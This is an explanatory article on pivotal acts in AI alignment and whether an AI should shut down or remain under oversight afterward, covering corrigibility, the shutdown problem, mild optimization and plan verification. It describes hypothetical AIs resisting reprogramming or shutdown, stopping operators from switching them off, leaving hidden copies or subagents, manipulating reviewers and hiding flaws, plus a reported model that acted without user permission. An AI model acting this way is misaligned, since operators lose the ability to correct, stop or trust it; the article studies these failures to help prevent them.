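# After a pivotal act: should the AI shut down or remain under oversight?

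## What a pivotal act is, and the choice that follows it

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, a pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by removing the danger from other AI projects. Writers who use the term mostly picture the first group to build a very capable AI having that AI carry out the act once. People would have to work out which act to choose and how to survive the attempt. After the act, someone would also have to decide what to do with the AI.

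### Why plan on a single act

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a written conversation from September 2021 between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. Yudkowsky began with a situation in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, exists and its builders could scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. He said that in the best case, with many social difficulties already resolved, very few groups would have such a system for the first three months to two years. Those groups could decide not to scale it far enough to destroy the world. Once the code had spread, far too many people would have to make the same decision, and he expects that somebody wouldn't.

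So a careful first group gains nothing lasting by being careful. It has a lead, and then the lead runs out. If the world is to outlive the lead, that group has to do something with its AGI that stops everyone else from ending the world later. Yudkowsky added that if the job didn't need superintelligence, people could go and do it now, and that as far as he could tell no such human-sized act exists. (He also holds that no weak act by an AI would be enough.)

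A single act is attractive because it requires comparatively little. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering without killing practically everybody. He did not insist on proofs of safety or an AI with exactly human values, but he thought even this lower standard was beyond existing techniques.

The lead might last longer than Yudkowsky supposes, or the groups that catch up might be more careful. Ngo thought people might build systems that help solve alignment before they build any that would try to take over, and he suggested "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can" as the pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that an AI doing this would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than having it design nanotechnology, which he already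 called lethally dangerous. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, rejects the plan itself in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* and argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* for many acts by many institutions instead.

In Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, the AI builds self-replicating nanoscale machines that work in the open air, and its makers use them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. He does not propose to do this. The AI would have to handle endless complicated details correctly for the machines to work in the open world, so he thinks it would be easier to align an AI to perform other acts. He uses the example because it has about the right power, because it is about as far outside what respectable politics will discuss as the real act would be, and because he can tell anyone who is appalled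 that he isn't planning it. He did not name the act he has in mind. This makes his position hard to assess, and an objection that applies only to melting GPUs does little to refute it.

### The guarded definition

Alignment researchers define a "pivotal act" as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference a billion years later. An AI converting every reachable galaxy into paperclips would be an existential catastrophe. A mass malfunction in which driverless cars run down pedestrians would be terrible, but it would not qualify because humanity would recover.

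"Pivotal" originally covered both good and bad events, so an AI turning the world into paperclips would also have been a "pivotal event". Researchers repeatedly found that they lacked a precise term for the good ones. By late 2021 usage had shifted, and "pivotal act" now means only a good event that fundamentally changes the situation, either by securing a good outcome or by making one far more likely.

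The words "more likely" also cover an example that looks quite unlike melting chips. Suppose an AI understands matter and engineering very well but, by design, does not model human minds in any detail. Its operators order a device that scans human brains and runs them as software with as little error as possible. They scan fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers then have about 27 years to think for each day that passes outside, and more than 800 years for each month.

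This does not save the world. The uploaded researchers still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. But beforehand they were in an equal-speed race against everybody else, and now they have practically unlimited time to check their work. (The plan also sidesteps part of the trouble with Ngo's suggestion, since here people do the alignment research and the AI only has to build the scanner. Whether an AI could build a good scanner while knowing so little about minds is another matter.)

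The term is "guarded" because the people who defined it expected others to stretch it. When someone shows that a project matters less than its supporters had hoped, the supporters answer that it is still *relevant* through some long chain of effects. The standard example is an AI sealed so tightly that it can only produce machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A checker verifies each proof and discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This is much safer than most uses of a powerful AI, but nobody knows how to save the world with it. A defender can say that it would advance mathematics and that mathematics helps alignment research. Both claims are true, but mathematics has many other inputs, so the AI would hardly change the odds of saving the world. The scanner, by contrast, produces uploads in a world that would otherwise have none.

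If a funder worried about extinction offers grants for "AI safety", applicants will also have a financial incentive to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on driverless trucks and unemployment, and to connect them to extinction through economic growth, friction between nations and arms races. The definition of a pivotal act exists partly to stop that sort of argument early.

A card game illustrates which acts count as pivotal. Somebody deals from a deck containing a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, until an ace turns up. Red aces are good and black ones are fatal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1% is nowhere near pivotal. The example doesn't set a numerical threshold. The people who use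 the definition concede that they reason this way only because nobody can put solid numbers on each intervention.

People have not kept to the definition very well. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Others use it more narrowly, for any act that relieves time pressure by stopping competing AI projects. *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* (2023) points out that uploading also counts, even though it does not directly stop anybody from building a dangerous AI and only makes it very probable that someone will soon be able to stop them.

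In the chip example, melting every GPU once and then doing nothing looks like a delay. It would meet the strict definition only if people used the delay to do something that changed the final outcome, or if something, most obviously the AI, prevented the chips from being rebuilt.

### Task AIs and sovereigns

What happens after a pivotal act depends largely on the kind of AI that performed it. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. This task AI carries out one order, then waits for the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of AI a genie. He calls the alternative a sovereign, which acts on its own judgement in pursuit of long-term goals, with no end date and no need for further orders.

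The entry gives several reasons why a task AI might be easier to build safely. It can stop and ask when an order is ambiguous, if it notices the ambiguity. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And a description of what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients, though hard to write, is probably shorter than a description of everything people value. Building a task AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The disadvantage is that a task AI tempts its users for as long as they have it, while a sovereign tempts its makers mainly during development.

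The operators are the people entitled to instruct, correct and stop the AI. Oversight is their continuing ability to see what the AI does and to correct or stop it. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with correction and shutdown and does not resist or manipulate its operators.

An AI won't have that last property by default. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of someone who tells an AI to cause as many paperclips to exist as possible, then changes their mind and asks for staples. The AI won't cooperate with the reprogramming, because its current goal is paperclips and it would make fewer of them if it made staples. It doesn't need malice or a wish to survive to resist. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky collects principles meant to prevent this kind of behavior in what he calls a "Bounded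 Thing", an AI that exists to do one task, or one class of tasks, without destroying the world.

One commenter under the Arbital entry described how a well-behaved task AI would work in a loop. People set a short-term objective, and the AI describes its plan and the probable consequences. People check these, the AI acts while trying to avoid unnecessary effects, and people review the results before making the next request. The commenter thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build. In the same exchange, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the loop added much safety relative to its drawbacks. He thought that involving a person in every medium-term or long-term decision would rapidly become impractical. He described a variant in which the AI consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have ordered, then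 does that. This variant makes it harder to distinguish an AI that takes orders from one that runs on its own.

### Shut down, or stay

The choice came up in April 2023, in the discussion under the blog post *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* The author argues that a superintelligence will eventually do whatever it decides, on reflection, that it would rather do, so the long-term job is to build one that really wants a flourishing future. In a footnote, the author warns against trying this first and calls it "dumb" to attempt such an AI, known as a sovereign, in a hurry. Beginners should aim much lower, at a minimal pivotal act that ends the immediate danger and gives humanity time to work out the rest.

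A reader wasn't sure that the lower target, a pivotal act, was any safer. The reader suggested that an AI that creates a flourishing civilization will probably like the result and so keep wanting it, while a pivotal act gives the AI nothing to like. Another commenter answered that corrigibility was meant to avoid this problem by having the AI do a simple task in a very specific way that rules out killing everyone, so the AI needn't care about people at all. The reader granted the point but asked what people could do if the AI destroyed the GPUs and they then discovered that the overall danger had gone up.

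The reader then considered two options. If the AI performs the act and shuts itself down, it cannot correct any problem that emerges later, so this option requires "a very high level of perfection and foresight". If the AI stays to look after the outcome, it will do more than a pivotal act, and the plan loses the appeal of a single limited task. The reader thought that such an AI's goals should be developed further "in collaboration with humanity".

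It's a good question, but each side of the fork covers two situations that have rather little in common.

In a *permanent shutdown*, the AI stops and nobody can start it again, because no working copy survives. The AI must therefore foresee everything that could go wrong after it stops. If the nanomachines missed a warehouse of chips, or the brain scans contain a flaw that shows only after a few subjective centuries, the people who are left (uploaded or otherwise) must manage without the AI. Any self-replicating machines it has already released will also keep running unless it designed them to stop. Even getting an AI to finish a task and then do nothing more is an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky's test case is an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then stops.

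In a *suspension* the AI also stops, but the operators keep it intact and can wake it if something goes wrong. At first, outsiders couldn't tell this from a permanent shutdown. The AI's makers still need some foresight, because a suspended AI isn't watching for faults, and people have to notice them while there is still time to act. Whether a shutdown is permanent can also be an accident. If an AI that runs on GPUs melts every GPU in the world, it switches itself off, and it can be restarted only if someone has a stored copy and can make more chips.

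An AI can also stay in different ways. An AI *running under human oversight* remains active while its operators watch it, correct it and, if they choose, stop it. It might look for new chip factories and report them, or check the uploads for errors that build up over time. This is more than one act, as the reader said, but people have ordered the further acts or had a real chance to refuse them. However, the AI has to remain corrigible for years, through situations that its makers never tested. And if the operators let it predict their answers, as in Christiano's variant, they will have to keep checking the predictions, or they will have little real oversight.

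An AI that stays in charge on its own judgement is a sovereign, whatever its makers called it. It decides which factories are threats, what to do about them, and whether the fifty researchers' solution is good enough to use, and no operator can overrule it. The reader's phrase "stays in charge" suggests this outcome, but the remark about collaboration suggests something much closer to oversight, and the two have different arguments for and against them.

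A group need not choose one permanent outcome. It could keep its AI running under oversight for a year, then suspend it, and erase the stored copy ten years later. But some choices can't be undone. Nobody can restart an erased AI, and a sovereign that disagrees with its former operators need not return control to them. People can still change the outcome after a suspension or under working oversight, and so can anyone who takes control from them.

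## What it takes for an AI to finish a task and stop

A group that plans to shut its AI down after the pivotal act, whether permanently or until it is needed again, assumes that the AI will finish the act and then stop. When people give one another orders like this, they rarely have to explain what stopping means. Writing such an order as a goal for a very capable AI is much harder, and most of the difficulty is in specifying that it should stop.

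### A bounded goal that never ends

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, since there is always another paperclip to make.

Other goals fail less obviously. The entry borrows its example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey had been more careful. He sets a deadline of 1 p.m. and gives the broomstick a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average:

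U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1 p.m., and U = 0 otherwise.

This looks safe because it concerns one cauldron and one deadline. A full cauldron already gets the highest possible score, so flooding the workshop adds nothing.

But the broomstick can't observe its score directly. It has to choose the policy π (a plan of action) with the highest *expected* utility, which is the average score over everything that might be true. When the only scores are 1 and 0, that average is simply the probability of success:

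E[U | π] = 1 × P(full | π) + 0 × P(not full | π) = P(full | π).

A sensible reasoner never puts this probability at exactly 1. The broomstick's camera might be faulty, or its memory might be corrupt. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and stops now, its expected utility is 0.999. If it instead adds another bucket, tests the camera and guards the cauldron until one o'clock, it can become 99.99% sure, which raises its expected utility to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the utility function doesn't penalize effort, so the broomstick carries on. At 99.99% it faces the same choice for a gain of 0.00009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so a more laborious policy always scores slightly better, and the broomstick will work as hard as it can.

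An AI that gets a score of 1 if no GPU in the world works on a certain date has reason to keep acting even once it is 99.9% sure that it has melted them all. The chips are slightly more likely to stay melted while it is on guard, so it has reason to search the warehouses again, watch anyone who knows how to make chips, and stop its operators from switching it off early. Its makers ordered a single act, but this score gives the AI reason to act as something close to a sovereign until that date.

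A commenter under *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* suggested penalizing every step of computation, with a penalty that starts very small and rises steeply. The AI would then stop once the penalty for the next check outweighed the check's value. The makers would also have to penalize computation by anything the AI builds, or it could reduce its penalty by building a second machine to do the checking.

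### Good enough

Another fix is to let the agent accept any policy whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95. Arbital tentatively accepts this as a real task. The broomstick can find a plan that will very probably fill the cauldron, carry it out and do no more. Every plan above the threshold counts the same, so a more strenuous plan is no longer better.

Unfortunately, the plan that floods the workshop also qualifies, because a 99.999999% chance of success clears a 95% threshold just as a 96% chance does. The threshold allows the agent to stop but doesn't require it to, and which acceptable plan it carries out depends on how it searches.

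An agent that settles for good enough could accept a plan to rewrite itself as a maximizer, since a maximizer would very probably fill the cauldron. The agent has no objection to keeping its current way of choosing or to adopting another. Maximizing can also return without a rewrite, at any of the many steps in a long piece of reasoning where taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking any adequate one.

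The missing property is *mild optimization*. An AI with this property does its job adequately without straining to do it better. If its operators ask for one pink car, it paints one car pink and doesn't keep working for tiny improvements in its score. An impact penalty, which lowers a plan's score for its side effects, is a separate safeguard, and the two complement each other. An AI that tries too hard to reduce its impact to zero will tend to find any flaw in the definition of impact.

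Nobody has a complete design for mild optimization. One partial idea is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the plans it might ordinarily consider, instead of choosing the best one. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic. Even if every catastrophic plan ranks in the top 1%, the chance of picking one is one in ten thousand.

This protection is weakest for a pivotal act. Hardly any ordinary plan would end the danger from rival AI projects, so a plan chosen at random from the top 1% will almost certainly fail to end it. The designers could narrow the choice to the top billionth, but catastrophic plans are a thousand times more common than one in a billion, so every plan in that range could be catastrophic.

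*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that the field should do considerably more work on agents that don't maximize any objective function, as a complement to quantilizers and similar ideas.

Whatever the design, the mildness has to extend to anything the AI builds. A clever, lazy person might decide that the easiest way to get a job done is to build an AGI to do it, because building it takes a bounded amount of effort and the AGI then does the hard work. A mild optimizer could reason the same way unless its design counts the second AI's effort as its own.

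Designers can also limit what the AI can do. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes this as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to make sure it returns the right answer. Designers can also withhold any power that the AI's task doesn't require, so that it can do less damage if it fails to stop.

Such limits are harder to impose than they look. More power helps with almost any goal, so the designers have to counter the AI's incentive to acquire it wherever that incentive arises. A general intelligence also doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that its designers could build to different strengths. An agent that simply picks the plan with the highest expected utility has no "drive" or "emotion" to remove, though many people have suggested curbing an AI's ambition that way. The limits also have to apply inside the AI, because a subprocess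 that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" has no stopping point either. And an AI has to be very capable to carry out a pivotal act. If it can destroy every GPU on Earth, it can presumably also stay active afterward to keep anyone from replacing them.

### Two strawberries on a plate

The strawberry problem, Yudkowsky's order to put two cell-for-cell identical strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else, combines these demands. (The molecules may differ.)

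The demand for identical cells tests capability. No existing technology can copy a strawberry that exactly, so the AI would probably have to invent some form of nanotechnology. The demand for strawberries tests direction, since an AI that makes them when it could have done something else must have the goal its makers meant to give it. The instruction to "do nothing else" tests whether the AI is corrigible or understands extremely well what people mean by doing nothing.

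A sceptic objected that this last clause has no clear boundary. The atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere, and even an AI that did all its research in simulation would use electricity. A defender of the problem answered that the clause only forbids the AI from steering the large-scale state of the world or disturbing it directly. People could put all the necessary supplies in a room, or a football stadium if need be, and have the AI work there.

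The sceptic preferred a test in which a simple robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee with whatever it finds. Anyone could check whether it had affected anything outside the house. But the robot could be far less intelligent, and people understand coffee well enough to supervise every step. They could even fit the robot with a camera and steer it by remote control. The coffee test therefore leaves out the hard part, which is getting an AI to stop when it can do things that its operators can't do or follow.

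A deeper objection is that trained minds don't work like this. One critic expects an AI's goals to grow out of habits that training rewarded. A system learning to solve mazes first picks up a rule such as "go towards the red exit when it is near". Later it learns to plan, and its planning serves the same ends. The critic thinks most goals formed this way will push the AI to find more mazes. Even if the order were to breed one puppy, which the critic considers a much easier goal to instil than copying a strawberry, the AI would repeat the thinking that produced the first puppy and look for a way to produce another. It would also notice that it can't produce a second puppy if somebody switches it off.

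This was the critic's first attempt to put an intuition into words, and it depends on a particular theory of how training shapes goals. People are only a partial counterexample, because they stop after baking a cake but then pursue something else they want, while the strawberry problem requires a mind that wants nothing further. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking the user's permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of a successor nearly two months later. The shelved model's reported fault was overstepping during a task, which is different from carrying on after the task is finished.

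The same critic also thinks the problem is an unfair test of alignment, because an AI that cared about people would fail it. About 1.8 people die every second, and to pass, the AI would have to put its strawberries on the plate and then stand by while people died and other groups brought the world closer to a catastrophe. So humanity could survive AGI without anyone solving the strawberry problem, which might be harder than anything people need to solve. The critic would rather study how to make an AI that cares about dogs, because some people care about dogs, which proves that a mind can have such a goal. Nobody has comparable proof that a mind can have the goal "copy one strawberry and do nothing else".

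The defender replied that the problem resembles the pivotal acts he finds most promising, both in kind and roughly in difficulty. He didn't describe those acts, so his claim is hard to check. But he and the critic may be answering different questions. The critic has a good case if the question is whether an AI is aligned at all, since a caring AI fails the test for a creditable reason. A plan to shut the AI down has a narrower requirement, that the AI leave the world alone when its task is over, even where things are still going badly. An AI that can't do this is a poor candidate for shutdown even if its values are good, and the strawberry problem does test for this ability.

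### What "off" has to mean

Even if an AI will obey an order to stop, its makers still have to define what stopping is. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) divides the work into two tasks. The first is to write a *shutdown utility function*, a goal the AI best achieves by safely suspending itself to disk. The second is to combine this goal with the AI's ordinary one, so that a button switches between them and the AI has no incentive to press the button or to keep people from pressing it. Writing a shutdown routine into the code isn't enough. *Utility indifference* explains that an AI that learns to modify itself would remove the routine, possibly while hiding that it had done so.

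Even a goal as simple-sounding as being switched off has the same problem as the cauldron. The AI can't be certain that it will stay off, since somebody might restart it by accident. It can make a restart less likely by first building a subagent, another AI or machine that can keep acting after the AI has stopped. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, the subagent takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure that the original never runs again. His specification rules this out. It also forbids a hidden copy that would keep pursuing the AI's previous goal after the original had shut down.

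Conitzer (2026) meets the same difficulties in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, which examines AIs that seek their own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) also propose this idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Conitzer wants the AI to stop "gracefully and quickly", without blowing up the world to switch itself off, launching further AIs to confirm that it has succeeded, or delaying the shutdown while it rearranges the world so that its plan can't fail.

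The exact wording of the goal matters too. If the goal is to press a button, the AI might find a way to press it without switching itself off, and then gather resources to make sure it was pressed, or press it many more times to be safe. If the goal is to be off, blowing up the world would also achieve it. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

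An AI that tried to make sure nobody ever started it again would never run out of precautions to take, because that goal covers the entire future. Being stored on disk and inactive is a goal the AI can finish, although it would still need a threshold or some mildness to keep it from checking forever. A group that wants a permanent shutdown would therefore probably do better to give the AI the goal of suspending itself and then erase the stored copy by hand, so that the AI never has permanence as a goal.

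*Shutdown utility function* considers assigning every outcome the same utility, so that the AI has nothing to strive for. The AI would then have no reason to switch itself off either. Its internal systems would keep running, and what they did might well be coherent and harmful. Mickey's careful broomstick is in this position at one minute past one, when nothing it does can change its score any more, so its goal gives it no reason not to destroy the world that afternoon.

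The entry adds two requirements to its definition of safe shutdown, because a rock would satisfy a looser one. First, the function has to work in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if its designers had given it that goal instead. Second, the agent has to shut down safely even if it could bring about any other outcome directly, as a single action. The second requirement is severe because the AI has to stop on the grounds that stopping scores best, and its designers can't count on every worse option being out of its reach.

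### The pink car and the machines left behind

Even if an AI shuts down correctly, the processes it started may continue. Suppose an AI is ordered to paint a car pink, and it starts by building self-replicating nanomachines to do the painting. Halfway through, the operators see something wrong and press the shutdown button. The AI suspends itself to disk as its designers intended, but the nanomachines keep replicating, and the system that understood them best is now off.

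To avoid this, the AI needs an *abortable plan*, one that can switch at any point to a plan whose total effect on the world is small. An AI with an abort button would design the nanomachines from the start so that a single instruction makes all of them, including any copies they have made, quietly destroy themselves with very little further work by the AI. The total includes what the plan has already done as well as what the abort does, so the AI has to keep a low-impact way to abort at every stage and can't just add an off-switch at the end. This may rule out the quickest plans.

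The goal to pair with such a button is an abort utility function. An AI with this goal would safely end all its earlier plans, with little impact on the world, and then suspend itself with its log files intact so that people could find out what it had been doing. This function is harder to write than a plain shutdown function, and *Shutdown utility function* recommends solving the plain one first.

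A pivotal act fits this definition badly. If the operators abort the chip-melting plan after a day, the nanomachines can dissolve, but the chips they have reached stay melted, and the total effect is already enormous. The plan is fully abortable only until the machines first do serious damage. After that, the operators can still prevent further damage, which is worth a lot, but they can't return the world to roughly where it was.

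The brain-scanning plan is easier to abort at first, because its operators can dismantle the scanner and lose only the cost of building it. Once the first uploaded researcher is running, however, clearing everything away may amount to killing someone.

### Principles for a system that stops

*Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* challenged readers to write down principles for a bounded system before Yudkowsky published his own list. His list later appeared as Yudkowsky's *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. It comes from an online novel he was co-writing, in which dath ilan is a fictional world whose researchers have worked out how they would build a limited AI if they ever had to do it in a hurry. These are the principles that bear most directly on stopping:

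- Taskishness. The task has bounds in space, time, knowledge and effort, and its makers state outright that a 99.9% chance of success is just as good as 99.99%. This applies to every subtask as well. In programming terms, the AI uses only "for" loops, which run a set number of times, and never "while" loops, which run until some condition changes. It doesn't think until it finds a strategy. It thinks until it finds one or five minutes have passed.
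- Mild optimization. Outside small formal problems that its makers fully understood in advance, the AI looks for an adequate solution and stops looking when it has one. A very hard search ends in some extreme corner of the possibilities, where other things are likely to be extreme too and to break.
- Bounded utilities and probabilities. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the AI sets a floor, perhaps one in a million, under the probabilities it will consider. If it can't find an adequate plan without weighing less likely events than that, it halts and reports an error. An AI built like this wouldn't conquer the universe over a remote chance that somebody might restart it.
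- Low impact. The AI looks for a solution with few effects beyond those that almost any ordinary way of doing the task would have.
- Myopia. Where the work divides into short stages, a separate copy of the AI handles each one and doesn't look beyond the end of its own stage.
- Separate questioners. A different component asks whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year. It answers yes or no, and the part that writes the plans can't use the answer to improve them.
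- Whitelisting. The makers list what is permitted, because they could never finish a list of what isn't.
- Shutdownability and abortability. Every machine and every plan that the AI produces has its own off-switch, and the operators can use these one at a time or all together. An off-switch that works on only one broomstick is no help if that broomstick has already animated others.

Much of the list answers the cauldron example point by point, but it is written in English and is not yet a design. In the novel, the researchers regard making a button that the AI won't try to influence as an elementary problem. Yudkowsky reports that in the real world, MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he also remarks that ideas on the level of "low impact" have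 always seemed easy to propose and harder to solve in time.

Other researchers doubt particular items, such as myopia. One objection is that a short-sighted AI is weaker, so anyone who relies on myopia should name the pivotal act that the weaker AI could still perform. Another is that the world isn't divided into short stages. An AI that handles a rock for one minute has to understand that the rock lasts for centuries, and it may be hard to build a mind that thinks about the long term without coming to care about it.

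Paul Christiano thought that a list of properties such as "shuts down when asked" was at the wrong level of abstraction, and that it would be more useful to study what makes a system behave in these ways. He imagined an AI whose operators have told it to turn off. It could turn itself off promptly and either shut down its other systems too or leave them running. It could stay on, or deliberately leave something behind, and try but fail to keep the operators from giving it a low rating. Or it could stay on and overpower the operators so that they can't give it a low rating.

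The ratings fall with each of these behaviors until the last, which scores at least as well as honest cooperation. Christiano found some hope in this dip. The good behavior and the disastrous one get their high ratings for quite different reasons, so the line between them may be a natural one that an AI could learn without an exact definition. He called this a vague intuition and didn't think any existing method exploited it reliably. The dip is less comforting for operators who have just pressed the button, because a sufficiently capable AI that hadn't stopped and cleaned up after itself would show them the same good result as one that had.

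## The argument that shutting down demands too much foresight

Suppose the designers solve these problems, so that the AI carries out its act and really does stop. The reader who raised the choice in April 2023 thought that this would still ask too much. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An intervention large enough to be pivotal has harmful effects that nobody can completely foresee.
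2. Some of these effects appear only after the act is over.
3. People can't repair them without the AI.
4. An AI that has permanently shut down can't repair them either.

If all four are true, the act has to be nearly right the first time. The fourth is true by definition, but a group can avoid it by suspending the AI instead of shutting it down permanently. The other three depend heavily on which act the group chooses and what the operators do before it.

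### How right the act has to be

It would be surprising if nanomachines that melted every GPU had no unwanted effects. The reader gave an example in the discussion under *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?*: if the AI melted every GPU and stopped, developers might move their work to CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, which can also run AI, though more slowly. Preventing that would mean destroying nearly all the world's computers, which the reader guessed would kill billions of people.

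A blog commenter predicted this particular effect, so it is foreseeable. It's much harder to predict how quickly developers would make the switch, or what governments would do to whoever had melted the chips.

The operators can't gain this foresight by practicing. *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. Yudkowsky also thinks the first attempt to run a dangerously capable AI has to succeed, since a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again. Christiano accepts this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to the essay, but thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before that attempt.

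Some of those experiments could test the act itself. The operators could release the nanomachines in a sealed building full of GPUs and watch them for a year. This test would probably show whether the machines stop replicating on command, but it would show very little about how a world without GPUs behaves. It might also use up most of the group's lead.

But "nearly right" is stricter than Yudkowsky's standard, which is only that the act shouldn't kill practically everybody. He expects nearly everyone to die without a pivotal act, so an act could have terrible faults and still be worth doing. A fault counts in favor of keeping the AI running only if the AI could later repair it and people could not repair it without the AI.

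### What people could repair without the AI

People can repair many of the AI's mistakes. If the nanomachines also destroyed the computers in hospitals, engineers could build simpler ones. If they missed a warehouse of chips, the police could seize it. But if the nanomachines kept replicating after the AI had stopped, people would have to fight a technology they couldn't have invented.

The most serious fault would be failing to remove the original danger. Suppose that two years after the act, a group that hid its chips is about to build an AI that could end the world. Stopping the group might require a second pivotal act, and if Yudkowsky is right that people can't perform one themselves, they would need an AI to do it.

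Christiano would dispute that people would be so helpless. He expects that by the time an AI can build nanotechnology that overpowers humanity, earlier systems will already have radically advanced human research or killed people by more ordinary means. The people left after the act might therefore have many weaker AIs to help them. This is a good reply for some acts, but melting the GPUs would also remove most of those AIs. The brain-scanning plan would leave fifty very fast researchers to deal with any problems, but if the scans were faulty, the researchers best placed to fix them would be damaged themselves.

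A group could also choose an act that is easy to reverse. The machines might disable the chips in a way that a code could undo, instead of melting them. If hospitals began to fail, the operators could turn the hospitals' chips back on. But a rival who stole the code could turn on a data center. An act ends the danger only if the people who want to reverse it can't, so a group that makes the act reversible has to decide who can reverse it. Penalizing side effects might steer the AI towards gentler plans, but a pivotal act has to change a great deal to succeed.

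### Checking the plan first

The operators could also look for faults before the act, while the AI can still change its plan. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes what this would take. People have to give a task AI enough examples, instructions and answers for three things to happen:

- The AI can recognize outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task.
- It can find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects.
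- The people can confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

It is hard even to get the AI to recognize success. If someone holds a picture of a pink car up to a camera and tells the AI to make that happen, it might try to make the camera record more pink, or to make people photograph more cars. *Task identification problem* adds that with some designs the operators might not be able to use ordinary language and would have to rely on labeled examples.

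The foresight argument depends most on the last requirement, because a fault that people find in the plan is no longer hidden. *User querying* lists ways that asking the operators can fail. The AI might not flag everything that is bad, or the operators might not recognize a bad item. The AI might also flag so much that the worst item isn't among the thousand they have time to check. If the AI learns to avoid whatever the operators have called bad, it could end up choosing plans that are bad in ways they haven't noticed.

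The AI may also be unable to explain the problem. The entry gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, trying to tell a person why a move is risky. If the operators can't follow the explanation, they can only trust the AI blindly, and they might as well have told it not to do anything risky rather than have it consult them.

An AI that needs people's approval has a reason to influence them. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* explains that if an AI's goal involves its users, then by default it has an incentive to influence them. An AI that takes instructions would expect to succeed more often if the instructions were easier. Likewise, an AI that submits plans for review would expect to succeed more often if its reviewers were easier to satisfy.

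Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in *AGI Ruin*. If people need an AI to devise a pivotal act, its plan must use something they don't know, at the very least that these actions would lead to the result they want. They therefore can't rely on their own knowledge to work out all the plan's other effects. If they could follow all its effects in advance, Yudkowsky thinks, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field and couldn't have produced the plan. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of. He concludes that no plan could both save the world and be made safe by people checking it first.

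Christiano calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that in practically every field of research and development, it is much easier to check an answer than to produce one. As examples, he said in the discussion of his reply that a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it, and that it's much easier to tell whether someone has built a good GPU than to build one.

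Other people in the discussion offered counterexamples. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one found the flaw. Kempe's mistake was unintentional, and an AI trying to deceive people might hide a flaw in its plan much better. One critic added that the hard part of most expert work is knowing which questions to ask, and that a non-expert checking the work doesn't know which ones to ask either. Christiano answered that it seems much harder to make hardware that only looks useful than hardware that is useful. He thought that if someone then pointed out what was wrong with the hardware, people would find it easier to recognize that argument than it had been to create the deception.

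*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* guesses that if its author came to agree with Christiano that solutions are generally easy to check, most of the author's other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's too.

I would not expect Christiano's examples to carry over very well to a pivotal act.

A buyer can test a GPU before relying on it, but nobody can test a plan to melt every GPU on Earth before carrying it out. The operators also have to confirm that the plan does nothing terrible besides its task, which is harder than confirming that it works. For example, a chip can compute perfectly and still contain a circuit that its buyer would never have accepted.

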